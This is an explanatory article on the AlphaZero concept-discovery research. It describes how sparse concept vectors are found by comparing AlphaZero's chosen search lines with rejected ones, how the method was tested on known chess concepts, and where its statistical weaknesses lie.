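# Discovering concepts unknown to humans in AlphaZero and teaching them to chess grandmasters

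## AlphaZero and the chess knowledge already found in it

AlphaZero is a DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In one position it analysed, White's queen and rooks face a weakened black king, and most players would keep attacking by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 (Qc1) to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

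Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Thomas McGrath, Demis Hassabis, Ulrich Paquet and Been Kim asked whether moves like Qc1 express ideas that human chess lacks, and whether strong players can learn those ideas. They published their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in the journal PNAS on March 26, 2025. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues had already presented the method and the main results in an October 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

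### How AlphaZero chooses a move

For decades, the strongest chess programs searched an enormous number of continuations and judged positions with formulas that experts had written and tuned by hand. Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship, worked this way. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which still searched continuations but judged positions with a neural network. They gave it the rules of chess and almost nothing else about the game.

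The network is called a policy-value network because it has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 moves, since the encoding allows 73 ways of leaving each of the 64 squares. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value is a single number for the expected result, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. A value of 0.2 could mean, for instance, that the player to move is expected to win 30 percent of the time, draw 60 percent and lose 10 percent.

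Before choosing a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step, a simulation favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the position there, and the search averages that value into its estimate for every move on the path. Moves that continue to evaluate well receive the most visits, and in match play AlphaZero chooses the most visited one. A rollout is a single path through the tree, including its moves and the positions they produce.

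AlphaZero searches selectively, examining about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. It still needs the search, though. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its play as superhuman when the network and the search work together.

Training starts from a network with random parameters. The program plays both sides of a game, with 800 simulations before each move, and records two things for each position: the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the final result of the game, z. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

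$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where v is the network's value and p its policy. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's verdict, and the third keeps the parameters small.

Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, the network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on the first. The search shares are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the second term is 0.81. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the term falls to 0.57. The network now gives the first move the higher probability before any search, and the next search starts from this better guess. Over 44 million games and nine hours, this loop took the program from random play to beating Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

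### Elo ratings and chess terms

Chess players measure such a lead in Elo points. The standard formula gives the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, from their ratings R:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Schut and her co-authors look for interesting positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero that are 75 Elo points apart. By the standard formula, the stronger version's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{-75/400})$, or about 0.61. It might, for example, win 30 games in 100, draw 62 and lose 8. In the preprint they give 0.68, which would require a gap of about 131 points. The two versions are therefore closer in strength than a score of 0.68 suggests, although 75 points is still a lot at a level where most games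 end in draws.

Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column, a to h from White's left, and a number for its row, counted from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and pawns have no piece letter. An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks a check, and 0-0 means castling on the king's side, which shelters the king next to a rook. So 9.Bg5 is White's ninth move, a bishop to g5, and 9...h6 is Black's reply, a pawn to h6.

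Columns a to d form the queenside, and columns e to h form the kingside. Rxh5 continues a kingside attack, while Qc1 begins a transfer to the queenside. Schut and colleagues call an idea tactical if it aims at an immediate gain and strategic if it aims at a long-term one. Prophylaxis means preventing what the opponent wants to do. Material is the total value of a player's pieces, conventionally counted as nine points for a queen and six for a knight and bishop together.

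### Inside the network

The network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Fourteen grids describe the pieces and repetitions in the current position, another 14 do so for each of the seven positions before it, and the remaining seven record such things as castling rights and whose turn it is. These numbers then pass through a trunk of 19 residual blocks. A residual block takes the numbers from the previous block, adds a correction that it computes from them, and replaces any negative result with zero:

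$$z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{l-1} + g_l(z_{l-1})\big)$$

If one of the incoming numbers is 1.2 and the correction is 0.5, the block passes on 1.7; if the correction is −2, it passes on 0.

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. Each block in the trunk outputs 256 for every square, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 in total. These can be treated as coordinates, so every chess position is a point in a 16,384-dimensional space, with a different location at each layer. The search for concepts takes place in these spaces.

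Layer 19 is the last layer of the trunk, the part of the network that both outputs share. The network then splits into a value head (layers 20, 21 and 22) and a policy head (layers 23 and 24). Despite the numbering, layer 23 takes its input from layer 19, not layer 22. Layer 20 reduces the position to 64 activations and layer 21 has 256, whereas layer 23 keeps the full 16,384. McGrath and colleagues count 20 layers in the trunk because they include an initial, non-residual layer.

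### Probing for human concepts

Four of the six authors had worked with McGrath on an earlier study of these activations, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022), which looked for ideas that chess players already have. The team also included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They defined a concept as a predefined function that assigns a number to every position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores that Stockfish computes for king safety or piece mobility. The team took its concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and added 116 of its own.

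To find out whether the network represents a concept, McGrath's team trained a linear probe. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The sum is its estimate of the concept. With three activations of 2, 3 and 1, weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.2, and a constant of 0.1, the estimate is 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the network, and it penalises large weights, which drives many of them to zero. The team fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every concept, at every layer, and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during its training.

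A good probe score does not by itself show that AlphaZero learned a concept, because a chess position already contains everything needed to compute it. The network can only rearrange this information so that a weighted sum is enough to extract the concept. The team therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. For many concepts, both scored poorly while probes on the trained network scored well, so AlphaZero had learned to represent much of human chess knowledge in an accessible form without ever seeing a human game.

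Most of this happened in a short stretch of a million-step training run. Material began to predict the network's value output after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility made a detectable difference only after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the network's implicit relative piece values had settled near the textbook ones. Kramnik studied games between checkpoints before he had seen these results, and his account fits them. The 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version. The 32,000-step version misjudged attacks on the king and won one game in 100 against the 64,000-step version.

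AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans, however. Early in training, its policy gave all 20 possible first moves about equal probability, and by the end its choices were only as varied as a choice among seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, almost everyone before 1800 began by advancing the king's pawn, and first moves became more varied over time. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In one well-known opening position where experts consider two replies equally good, two runs gave about 90 percent of the probability to one reply and two other runs gave nearly as much to the other.

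Probing requires a label for every training position, so it can only look for concepts that people already have and can express as a formula. McGrath and colleagues found signs that this misses some of what AlphaZero has learned. Probe scores typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the later layers either select moves or compute something outside the list of concepts. Stockfish's scores for threats and material also became harder to predict from the network's activations as AlphaZero grew stronger. The team tried one method that needs no labels, which breaks the activations down into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers.

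A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept. Stockfish's score for imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, was readable from early layers but had almost no bearing on the final evaluation.

### What machines know and people do not

The 2022 paper closes by asking whether one can go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. To make that question more definite, Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, including both concepts and the abilities that rest on them. The earlier probes tested for knowledge in the overlap, M∩H. H−M is the knowledge only humans have, and M−H is the knowledge only the machine has. They hypothesize that M−H is not empty and that people can learn some of it.

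The paper's example of M−H is move 37 by AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

H and M are simplifications. H covers a whole community's knowledge, which no single player has, and M may vary from one training run to the next, as the disagreement over openings suggests. Schut and her co-authors name three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They count only the second and third as superhuman knowledge, but a brilliant move alone doesn't show which of the three produced it.

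## What counts as a concept

Schut and colleagues are looking for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't, so they need a definition of a concept that doesn't depend on people having a name for it. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. Knowledge here means information that helps to solve a task, and a unit is minimal, so it leaves out anything irrelevant to the task.

The paper's example is the concept of a beak. A person or program that has learned it can find the beaks on unfamiliar birds, so the concept is useful. A lesson that also covered feather colour and the tree behind the bird would teach the same skill, but it would not be minimal.

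McGrath's team defined a concept as a function that somebody writes down in advance, which nobody can do for an unknown idea. Schut and her co-authors instead test whether one agent can pass a concept to another and make the second agent better at a task. If this works, the concept must be useful and self-contained enough to transfer. The test is much stricter about usefulness than about minimality, which means leaving out irrelevant information. A lesson that mixed beaks with wings would still help a learner to find beaks. Minimality therefore has to come mainly from the paper's mathematical representation of a concept.

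That representation rests on three assumptions. The network encodes concepts as linear directions in its activations, these directions are sparse, and every plan arises from one or more concepts.

### Concepts as directions

A direction is a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. As with a probe, a position's score is the weighted sum of its activations z, written v·z, and a higher score means more of the concept is present.

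The linearity assumption rules out some concepts. Suppose a layer had a single activation that recorded how far a pawn had advanced, with −1 for too little, 0 for just right and 1 for too far. No weight could give "just right" the highest score, because multiplying the three numbers by a weight leaves 0 in the middle. If an earlier layer had also computed the square of the number, the three cases would be (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the vector (0, −1) would give "just right" the highest score. A concept can therefore be complicated, as long as the network has done the complicated part before the layer under study.

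The probes McGrath's team trained are evidence that AlphaZero does this for many human concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also found directions for colours, textures and objects in image-recognition networks. The direction for "red" mattered to a network's recognition of fire engines, and the one for "striped" to its recognition of zebras.

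Schut's team also tested the assumption using concepts that people had already labelled. They fitted a vector to some examples of each concept, then counted how often it gave the higher score to the correct side of a new comparison. An uninformative vector would succeed about half the time. In the preprint, they report that vectors at layer 19 succeeded 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 percent for strategic themes from a set of test puzzles, and 76 percent on average for Stockfish's concepts. Results varied widely among the Stockfish concepts. Vectors for either side's mobility were right every time, whereas the vector for the difference between the two sides' pawn scores in the middlegame was right only 30 percent of the time. Such a failure could mean that the network does not encode the concept, that it encodes it nonlinearly, or that there were too few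 examples.

Kim and her co-authors warn that even a random set of images yields a vector, so finding one does not establish a concept. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for contrast, and kept a concept only if its effect on the network was consistent. The danger is greater in a layer with 16,384 activations, because a few dozen comparisons leave so many weights free that some vector will almost always satisfy them. A vector is evidence of a concept only if it also works on positions that were not used to find it.

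### Features that are not single directions

Researchers dispute whether neural networks in general store their knowledge as directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that they also disagree about what this hypothesis means. Some take it to mean that every feature has its own one-dimensional direction. Others take it to mean that representations add and scale, so that two features together are represented by the sum of their separate representations. The search for concepts in AlphaZero depends on the first interpretation.

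The months of the year are a standard counterexample to the idea that every concept is a single direction. Language models arrange them in a circle, with December next to January, whereas a single direction would put those two months at opposite ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes another case, in which a language model tracks a character count along a curve that winds through several dimensions. The paper explains the curve as a compromise between using one dimension, which is too few to keep the counts apart, and using a separate dimension for every count, which would be wasteful.

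Other quantities fall in between. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for several functions of a quantity that can each be read linearly from a model's activations. For dates, the most readable function is almost exactly the year, so one direction captures much of the information. For places in the United States, the analysis uses 32 functions.

Defenders of single directions reply that a direction can still pick out a point on a curve. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) argues that Monday is linearly separable from the other days of the week, even though the days may not lie along a line. Consistent with this, linear probes in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) identified individual values along a curved representation with an accuracy of 0.87 in the earliest layer and 0.99 in a later one. *From Data Statistics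 to Feature Geometry* adds that circles can arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional.

Even if the defenders are right, a search for single directions could split a curved concept into several seemingly unrelated vectors, or miss it. Schut and her co-authors accept that they may overlook nonlinear concepts, and claim only that linear ones are enough to find something useful. We can't tell from the examples of months and character counts how much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge is curved.

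### Sparse vectors and motivated plans

To make concepts minimal, Schut's team look for sparse vectors, which have few nonzero weights. They do this by finding the vector with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, the L1 norm of (1, 0, −2) is 3.

A vector that uses few activations doesn't necessarily represent a single idea. Sparsity works best if individual activations already have a meaning, and some of AlphaZero's seem to. In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues tracked one activation, aligned with the square e4, that was associated with opposing central pawns in every layer of the trunk. Another responded at first to an enemy bishop in the centre, and in later layers to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

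In other networks, single neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. A network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. If AlphaZero spreads its concepts this way, a sparse vector captures only part of a concept, or relies on a few activations that happen to occur alongside the concept.

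Schut and colleagues define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts, where "deliberate" means that there is a reason behind it. AlphaZero always aims for the best result, but on the way it may pursue narrower goals, such as controlling the board or capturing a particular piece. The remaining assumption, which connects vectors to play, is that plans in similar situations share such goals. AlphaZero's preference for one line of play over another can then be a clue to a concept.

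A line's higher value in the search is an unreliable clue to a concept, because it may come from a tactical detail that never occurs again. The authors acknowledge that many of their vectors apply to only one position, and they use a student network to filter these out.

### Static and dynamic concepts

A static concept is present in a single position, such as whether White has both bishops or how much space White controls. A dynamic concept appears in a sequence of positions. In the preprint's analogy, a static concept is like a car being on the highway, and a dynamic concept is like a car accelerating.

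The queen's retreat to c1 belongs to a dynamic concept. The queen looks passive there, and the move makes sense only with the moves that follow, in which the queen heads for c4 and a rook and a bishop regroup behind it. A plan can also be prophylactic, and the concept is then something the plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

Mathematically, a dynamic concept is still a single vector that scores one position at a time. What makes it dynamic is the comparison. If z⁺ stands for activations along the line that AlphaZero chose and z⁻ for activations along a line it rated lower, an active plan must satisfy

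$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every depth t. For a prophylactic plan, the inequality is reversed.

This condition is looser than the comparison with acceleration suggests. Suppose the chosen line scores 4, 3 and 2 at successive depths and the rejected line scores 3, 1 and 0. The inequality holds at each depth, even though the concept weakens along the chosen line. A vector for a static concept such as space could therefore pass as dynamic if AlphaZero's line only kept more space than the alternative. Conversely, the activations for a single position can carry some information about movement, because the network's input includes the seven preceding positions.

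### Motifs, probes and dictionaries

Chess players would probably call many of these concepts motifs or principles. A motif is a recognisable pattern, such as a queen sacrifice, and a principle is advice in words, such as "bring your king to safety". A concept vector assigns a score to every position but comes with no verbal description, so people can learn the concept only from examples. The concept may also combine several familiar motifs, or involve using a motif in a position where doing so goes against a principle.

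The most similar technique is the concept activation vector, which Kim and her co-authors introduced in 2017. A user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by the network's activations, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. To test whether stripes affect how the network recognizes zebras, the researchers shift the activations of zebra pictures slightly along the vector and measure the share of pictures whose zebra score rises.

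Been Kim is also an author of the AlphaZero paper, and both methods look for a direction that separates examples from counterexamples. For a concept activation vector, the examples come from a person who already has the concept in mind. This can be an advantage. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim said that experts in fields such as medicine often want to test their own ideas. In the search for dynamic concepts, AlphaZero's preferences replace the person's labels.

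Non-negative matrix factorisation needs no labels either. McGrath's team used it to compress AlphaZero's activations. They treated each square of the board as a list of 256 numbers and rebuilt that list from a small set of shared patterns, called factors. Neither the factors nor their amounts can be negative, so factors can only be added. For instance, with three numbers per square, the list (2, 1, 3) is twice the factor (1, 0, 1) plus the factor (0, 1, 1).

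The team computed 36 factors for each of 20 layers from 10,000 positions. One factor in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to a square. A factor like this applies to every square in the same way, whereas a concept vector has 16,384 weights and can treat e4 differently from d4. More importantly, factorisation selects factors that reconstruct the activations well, whether or not they affect the choice of move.

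A sparse autoencoder has the same aim but a much larger set of patterns, known as a dictionary. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations z into a long list of feature strengths f, then uses f to produce a reconstruction ẑ. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1\right]$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

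Both methods use the L1 norm, which an autoencoder applies to f and Schut's team apply to the weights of the concept vector. Penalising f means that each position activates few features, though a feature's direction may still involve every activation in the layer. An autoencoder also learns its whole dictionary of features together, using them to reconstruct all the activations it receives. Schut's team find each concept vector through a separate optimisation over preferred and rejected lines, without requiring it to reconstruct activations.

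A dictionary is therefore the better tool for surveying what a layer contains, while concept vectors are closer to the reasons for a decision. However, separate optimisations can find the same concept repeatedly, and the definition gives no rule for when two vectors are one concept. In the preprint's comparison of discovered and human-labelled concepts, 580 of 1,371 were dropped because their scores were almost perfectly correlated with those of others.

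*Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, but researchers often check the dictionary of features an autoencoder learns against known concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 features for Maia-2, a chess network that models players of different strengths, and measures how well individual features match 93 labelled chess concepts. Matches show that a dictionary has captured some chess, but a feature that represents a concept unknown to people would match none of the labels.

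Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined a dictionary with the comparison of lines. The network was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Poupart paired each starting position with a later position from a preferred line, and again with one from an inferior line, then divided the dictionary into common features c and differentiating features d. Besides the usual reconstruction, training minimised

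$$\lVert c^{+}-c^{-}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{+}\odot d^{-}\rVert_1$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features to be equal in the two lines. The second pushes each differentiating feature to be active in at most one of them. If such a feature has strengths of 3 and 2, it adds 6 to the loss; with strengths of 3 and 0, it adds nothing.

The separation worked only weakly. Poupart trained a probe to tell preferred from inferior lines and measured it by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Random guessing between two equal groups would score about 0.5. The probe scored 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. Poupart hand-picked two features to interpret, and they seemed to concern the protection of pieces and threats by rooks, both familiar to any club player.

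### Hard cases

Some plans serve two purposes. For example, AlphaZero's line might first gain space and then activate the pieces. Compared with the rejected line, it might be ahead by 2 on space and behind by 1 on activity at the first depth, then behind by 1 on space and ahead by 2 on activity at the second. A vector for either purpose alone would fail at one of the depths, but the sum of the two vectors puts the chosen line ahead by 1 at both. The sum therefore satisfies the inequalities even though it represents neither purpose alone. Schut and her co-authors compare the chosen line with several inferior ones to make such mixtures less likely, and they concede that a plan may contain multiple concepts. Their vectors are best regarded as candidates for units of knowledge, since neither the inequalities nor a successful transfer can show that a vector is indivisible.

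A vector may also group positions in which no person can see a common idea. It is still a concept under the definition if it helps another agent, which may be a neural network. This is reasonable in a search for unfamiliar knowledge, because requiring a recognisable theme would exclude the most unfamiliar finds. But a statistical regularity useful only to networks would also qualify. Schut's team admit that the common element in their own examples is not always clear, so only tests on people can show whether a vector is a concept for them.

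The preprint also includes an example of knowledge that people have and AlphaZero lacks. In a level endgame, AlphaZero pushes a pawn (58...g4) and forces an immediate draw. A grandmaster in the study called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and waited for White to make a mistake. Setting problems for a fallible opponent is useful, and players teach it to one another, so it meets the definition of a concept. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, an equally strong opponent, and has no incentive to choose a difficult draw over an easy one. Usefulness therefore depends on the task. In these experiments the task is to find AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who chose to preserve Black's winning chances here would have scored nothing.

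## Finding a concept vector from AlphaZero's search

Schut's team look for concepts that nobody has labelled by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search selects in a position with the lines it explored and rated lower. The network turns every position on these lines into activations. An optimisation then looks for the smallest vector that scores the selected line above the others.

Schut and colleagues developed this procedure because existing tools were poorly suited to AlphaZero. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, but they usually need continuous inputs, and AlphaZero's input mixes continuous numbers with yes-or-no entries. The team also wanted a method that covers the search as well as the network, since both help decide the move.

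### Games and positions

On fixed hardware, a fully trained AlphaZero always plays the same way. To get varied games, the team had it play 1,308 games against itself from many different positions in the *Encyclopedia of Chess Openings*, a standard catalogue. From these games, they kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves as best.

Each vector comes from one of these positions. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on this work, Schut (2025) describes collecting the positions, running the search on each, and then setting up an optimisation for each. The PNAS article is less explicit. It mentions a separate optimisation for every vector, but it also describes a vector as learned from games in which AlphaZero carried out similar plans, which could mean that several positions contribute. The thesis's account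 also explains why so many of the vectors applied to only one position.

### The chosen line and its rivals

The chosen rollout begins with AlphaZero's preferred move, continues with the opponent's best reply, and alternates this way to a depth T, where one unit of depth is one move by one player. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues used depths of 5 and 10, so the longer rollouts contain five moves by each side.

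A longer line shows more of a plan, but the search has examined its later moves less. If each move on the line received 70 percent of the visits to the position before it, about 134 of 800 simulations would reach depth 5 and only 23 would reach depth 10.

A subpar rollout is another path through the same tree, with a lower value or fewer visits. These two measures can disagree because of how the search divides its attention. From a position s, each simulation takes the move a with the highest total of

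$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N(s) counts the visits to the position and N(s,a) counts the visits to the move. C(s) sets how strongly the search explores.

Suppose a position has 100 visits and C is 1.25. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 79 visits and an average value of 0.30, for a total of about 0.394. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.26, for a total of 0.385, so the next simulation goes to A. B's average value is only 0.04 lower than A's, but B has far fewer visits because the network gave it a low probability from the start.

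The preprint's thresholds are a value gap of at least 0.20, a visit gap of 10 percent, or both. On AlphaZero's scale, a win and a loss differ by 2, so a value gap of 0.20 equals ten points over a hundred games. Move B would qualify as subpar by its visits but not by its value. A visit gap alone can therefore reflect the move probabilities the network assigned before the search more than a real difference in quality.

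The thresholds are meant to remove arbitrary choices. AlphaZero may prefer a line because it has more of a concept, as in active planning, or less, as in prophylactic planning. But when two lines are about equally good, the choice between them carries no information about a concept, so the team discard pairs whose values and visit counts are both similar.

A large gap can still have an uninteresting reason. If the rejected line simply loses a rook, the contrast will be clear, but the lesson will be something every beginner knows. It is an open question how much the choice of subpar lines affects the resulting concepts. Poupart, who sampled such lines from Leela Chess Zero, left for future work the questions of how deep the compared positions should be and how many initial moves the two lines may share.

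### Turning lines into inequalities

The team then runs every position on both lines through the network and records the activations at one layer. They focus on layers 19 and 23, which they thought most likely to contain new concepts. These activations are the z⁺ and z⁻ in the inequalities for active and prophylactic plans.

For a single position, reversing the inequalities only flips the sign of the concept vector. If v satisfies the inequalities for an active plan, −v satisfies the reversed ones and has the same L1 norm. A vector for "safer king" and one for "king in less danger" are therefore the same solution with opposite signs, and whether a plan counts as active or prophylactic depends on how someone interprets the vector.

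The score v·z also depends on the length of the activations z as well as their direction. Schut notes that a larger v·z corresponds to a higher cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, but this is true only if the activations being compared have the same length. With v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) score 3 and have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while (2, 0) scores only 2 but points in the same direction as v. A line can therefore score higher because its activations are larger, even if their direction matches v less closely.

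The team looked for concepts that matter to both players and concepts that matter only to the player making the plan. For the second kind, they applied the inequality at every second depth. One reason this makes sense is that the network's input represents the board from the perspective of the player to move, which changes after every move. A weight that corresponds to the planning player's king at depth 1 may therefore correspond to the opponent's king at depth 2. Poupart describes the same problem in Leela Chess Zero, where two similar boards produce quite different encodings if one has White to move and the other Black.

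So far, the chosen line has had one rival, which leaves it at the first move. The team add further rivals that follow the chosen line for a while and leave it later. If j is the depth at which a subpar line branches off, the full problem is

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le T-5$$

The limit of T − 5 gives every rival at least five moves to diverge. Using more rivals rules out more vectors, including some that fit only by accident or mix several ideas.

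The number of comparisons is still small. With T = 10 and one rival at each branching point, the rival that branches off at the start differs from the chosen line in ten positions, the next in nine, and so on down to five. This gives 45 comparisons, or about half as many if the concept concerns only one player. With T = 5, the rule leaves one branching point and five comparisons.

### Excluding the zero vector

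As written, this problem has a useless solution, the zero vector. If every weight is zero, both lines always score zero, so every inequality holds as a tie, and the L1 norm is zero, its minimum.

The usual remedy is to require the chosen line to score higher than its rival by at least 1, rather than at least as high. This margin of 1 is arbitrary, because a margin of 2 would only double every weight and leave the direction unchanged. Another remedy is to fix the size of the vector and make the smallest gap in score as large as possible, which finds the same direction.

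Schut and colleagues state the problem without a margin or a fixed size for the vector, both in the PNAS article and in the preprint, which names the software they used to solve it. They must have used some such constraint, since their vectors are not zero. The exact choice could matter because positions one move after a branch may differ only slightly, while positions ten moves later may differ a lot. If all these differences have to meet the same margin, the small early ones require larger weights and so influence the vector most.

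### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only three activations and the chosen line has one rival. At the first depth, the chosen line's activations minus the rival's are (2, 0, −1). At the second, they are (1, 4, 0). With a margin of 1, the weights must satisfy

$$2v_1 - v_3 \ge 1, \qquad v_1 + 4v_2 \ge 1$$

The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies both inequalities, giving 2 and 1, and has an L1 norm of 1. But the first inequality only needs v₁ to be 0.5. With that value, the second inequality falls short by 0.5. A weight of 0.125 on the second activation makes up the difference, because that activation has a coefficient of 4 in the second inequality. The result is v = (0.5, 0.125, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.625.

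No vector can do better. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.375 and the second by 0.25, then adding them, gives

$$v_1 + v_2 - 0.375\,v_3 \ge 0.625$$

The left side can never be larger than the sum of the three absolute values, so the norm must be at least 0.625.

The L1 norm also makes the third weight exactly zero. Minimising the sum of the squared weights instead would give about (0.41, 0.15, −0.19), which uses all three activations. The L1 norm grows by the same amount for each unit added to a weight's size, however large the weight already is, so minimising it puts weight only where it does most to satisfy the constraints.

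Suppose a second rival differs from the chosen line by (−1, 0, −2). The old vector gives this difference a score of −0.5, so it no longer works. The new optimum is (0.2, 0.2, −0.6), with a norm of 1. The third activation had zero weight in the first solution and now has the largest weight in magnitude. An additional rival can therefore correct a vector that fitted by accident, but the change also shows how much the answer may depend on which few lines the search happened to supply.

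Problems of this type are convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. But there may be more than one best solution. If two activations always rise and fall together, putting the weight on the first, putting it on the second, or splitting it between them gives the same norm and the same effect. We then can't learn anything about AlphaZero from which of these solutions the solver returns.

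### Why a solution proves little

With 16,384 weights to adjust and a few dozen inequalities at most, the optimisation will almost always find a vector that satisfies them. Even vectors with only one nonzero weight can point in 32,768 directions, because each weight can be positive or negative. Suppose each direction had an even chance of satisfying each inequality, independently of the others. About 1,024 directions would then satisfy five inequalities by luck, and about 32 would satisfy ten. Forty-five independent inequalities would eliminate all of them, but comparisons from a single position are far from independent, since most of the pieces stay on the same squares.

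Vectors with several nonzero weights have even more freedom. If no difference between two lines is a linear combination of the others, some vector can give each difference any score we choose. Even if we swapped the chosen and subpar positions in a random half of the pairs, some vector would still satisfy the resulting inequalities. The inequalities are impossible to satisfy together only when some positive mixture of the differences adds up to zero, as with (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where raising one score lowers the other. This will rarely happen with a few dozen differences in 16,384 dimensions.

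The sparsity of the solution is not evidence either. There is always a best solution with no more nonzero weights than there are inequalities, so a problem with five inequalities has a solution that uses at most five of the 16,384 activations. The same would be true of a network with random parameters.

Schut makes a related argument in an appendix to the thesis. A small neural network with enough weights can reproduce any labelling of a finite set of examples, so a sufficiently flexible decoder can read almost any concept out of an untrained network. Schut suggests limiting the decoder, and a single linear direction is very limited in that it can only take a weighted sum. But this protects against accidental fits only when there are enough comparisons to constrain the weights, and five comparisons from one position are too few.

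The problem is very different when one set of weights must work for many positions, as in the probe Poupart trained on lines from Leela Chess Zero. Even with all the features in the dictionary, the probe's F1 score was only 0.578. Some features had also become specific to particular lines of play, so Poupart compared them to look-up tables.

A general probe should be weak if good lines are good for many different reasons, so this result gives some support for looking at positions one at a time. It also reduces the concern that a concept vector might simply measure who is winning. The inequalities don't exclude such a vector, since the chosen line should usually score higher on that measure too. But if it explained most of AlphaZero's preferences, a single probe should separate the lines easily, and at least in Leela it didn't.

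### Testing the method on known concepts

The team could test whether vectors work on new positions only for concepts that already have labels. They used 80 percent of the examples to find each vector and the remaining 20 percent to test it.

The easiest concepts were the presence of particular pieces. Harder ones came from Stockfish's evaluation, whose concepts range from simple to complex, and from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles grouped by theme, such as vacating a square for another piece. The team also tested whether vectors could recognise openings. For concepts present in a single position, they required every position with the concept to score at least as high as every position without it, so ten positions of each kind would give 100 comparisons.

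Schut gives the share of held-out inequalities that the vectors satisfied at four layers:

| Known concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish concepts | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
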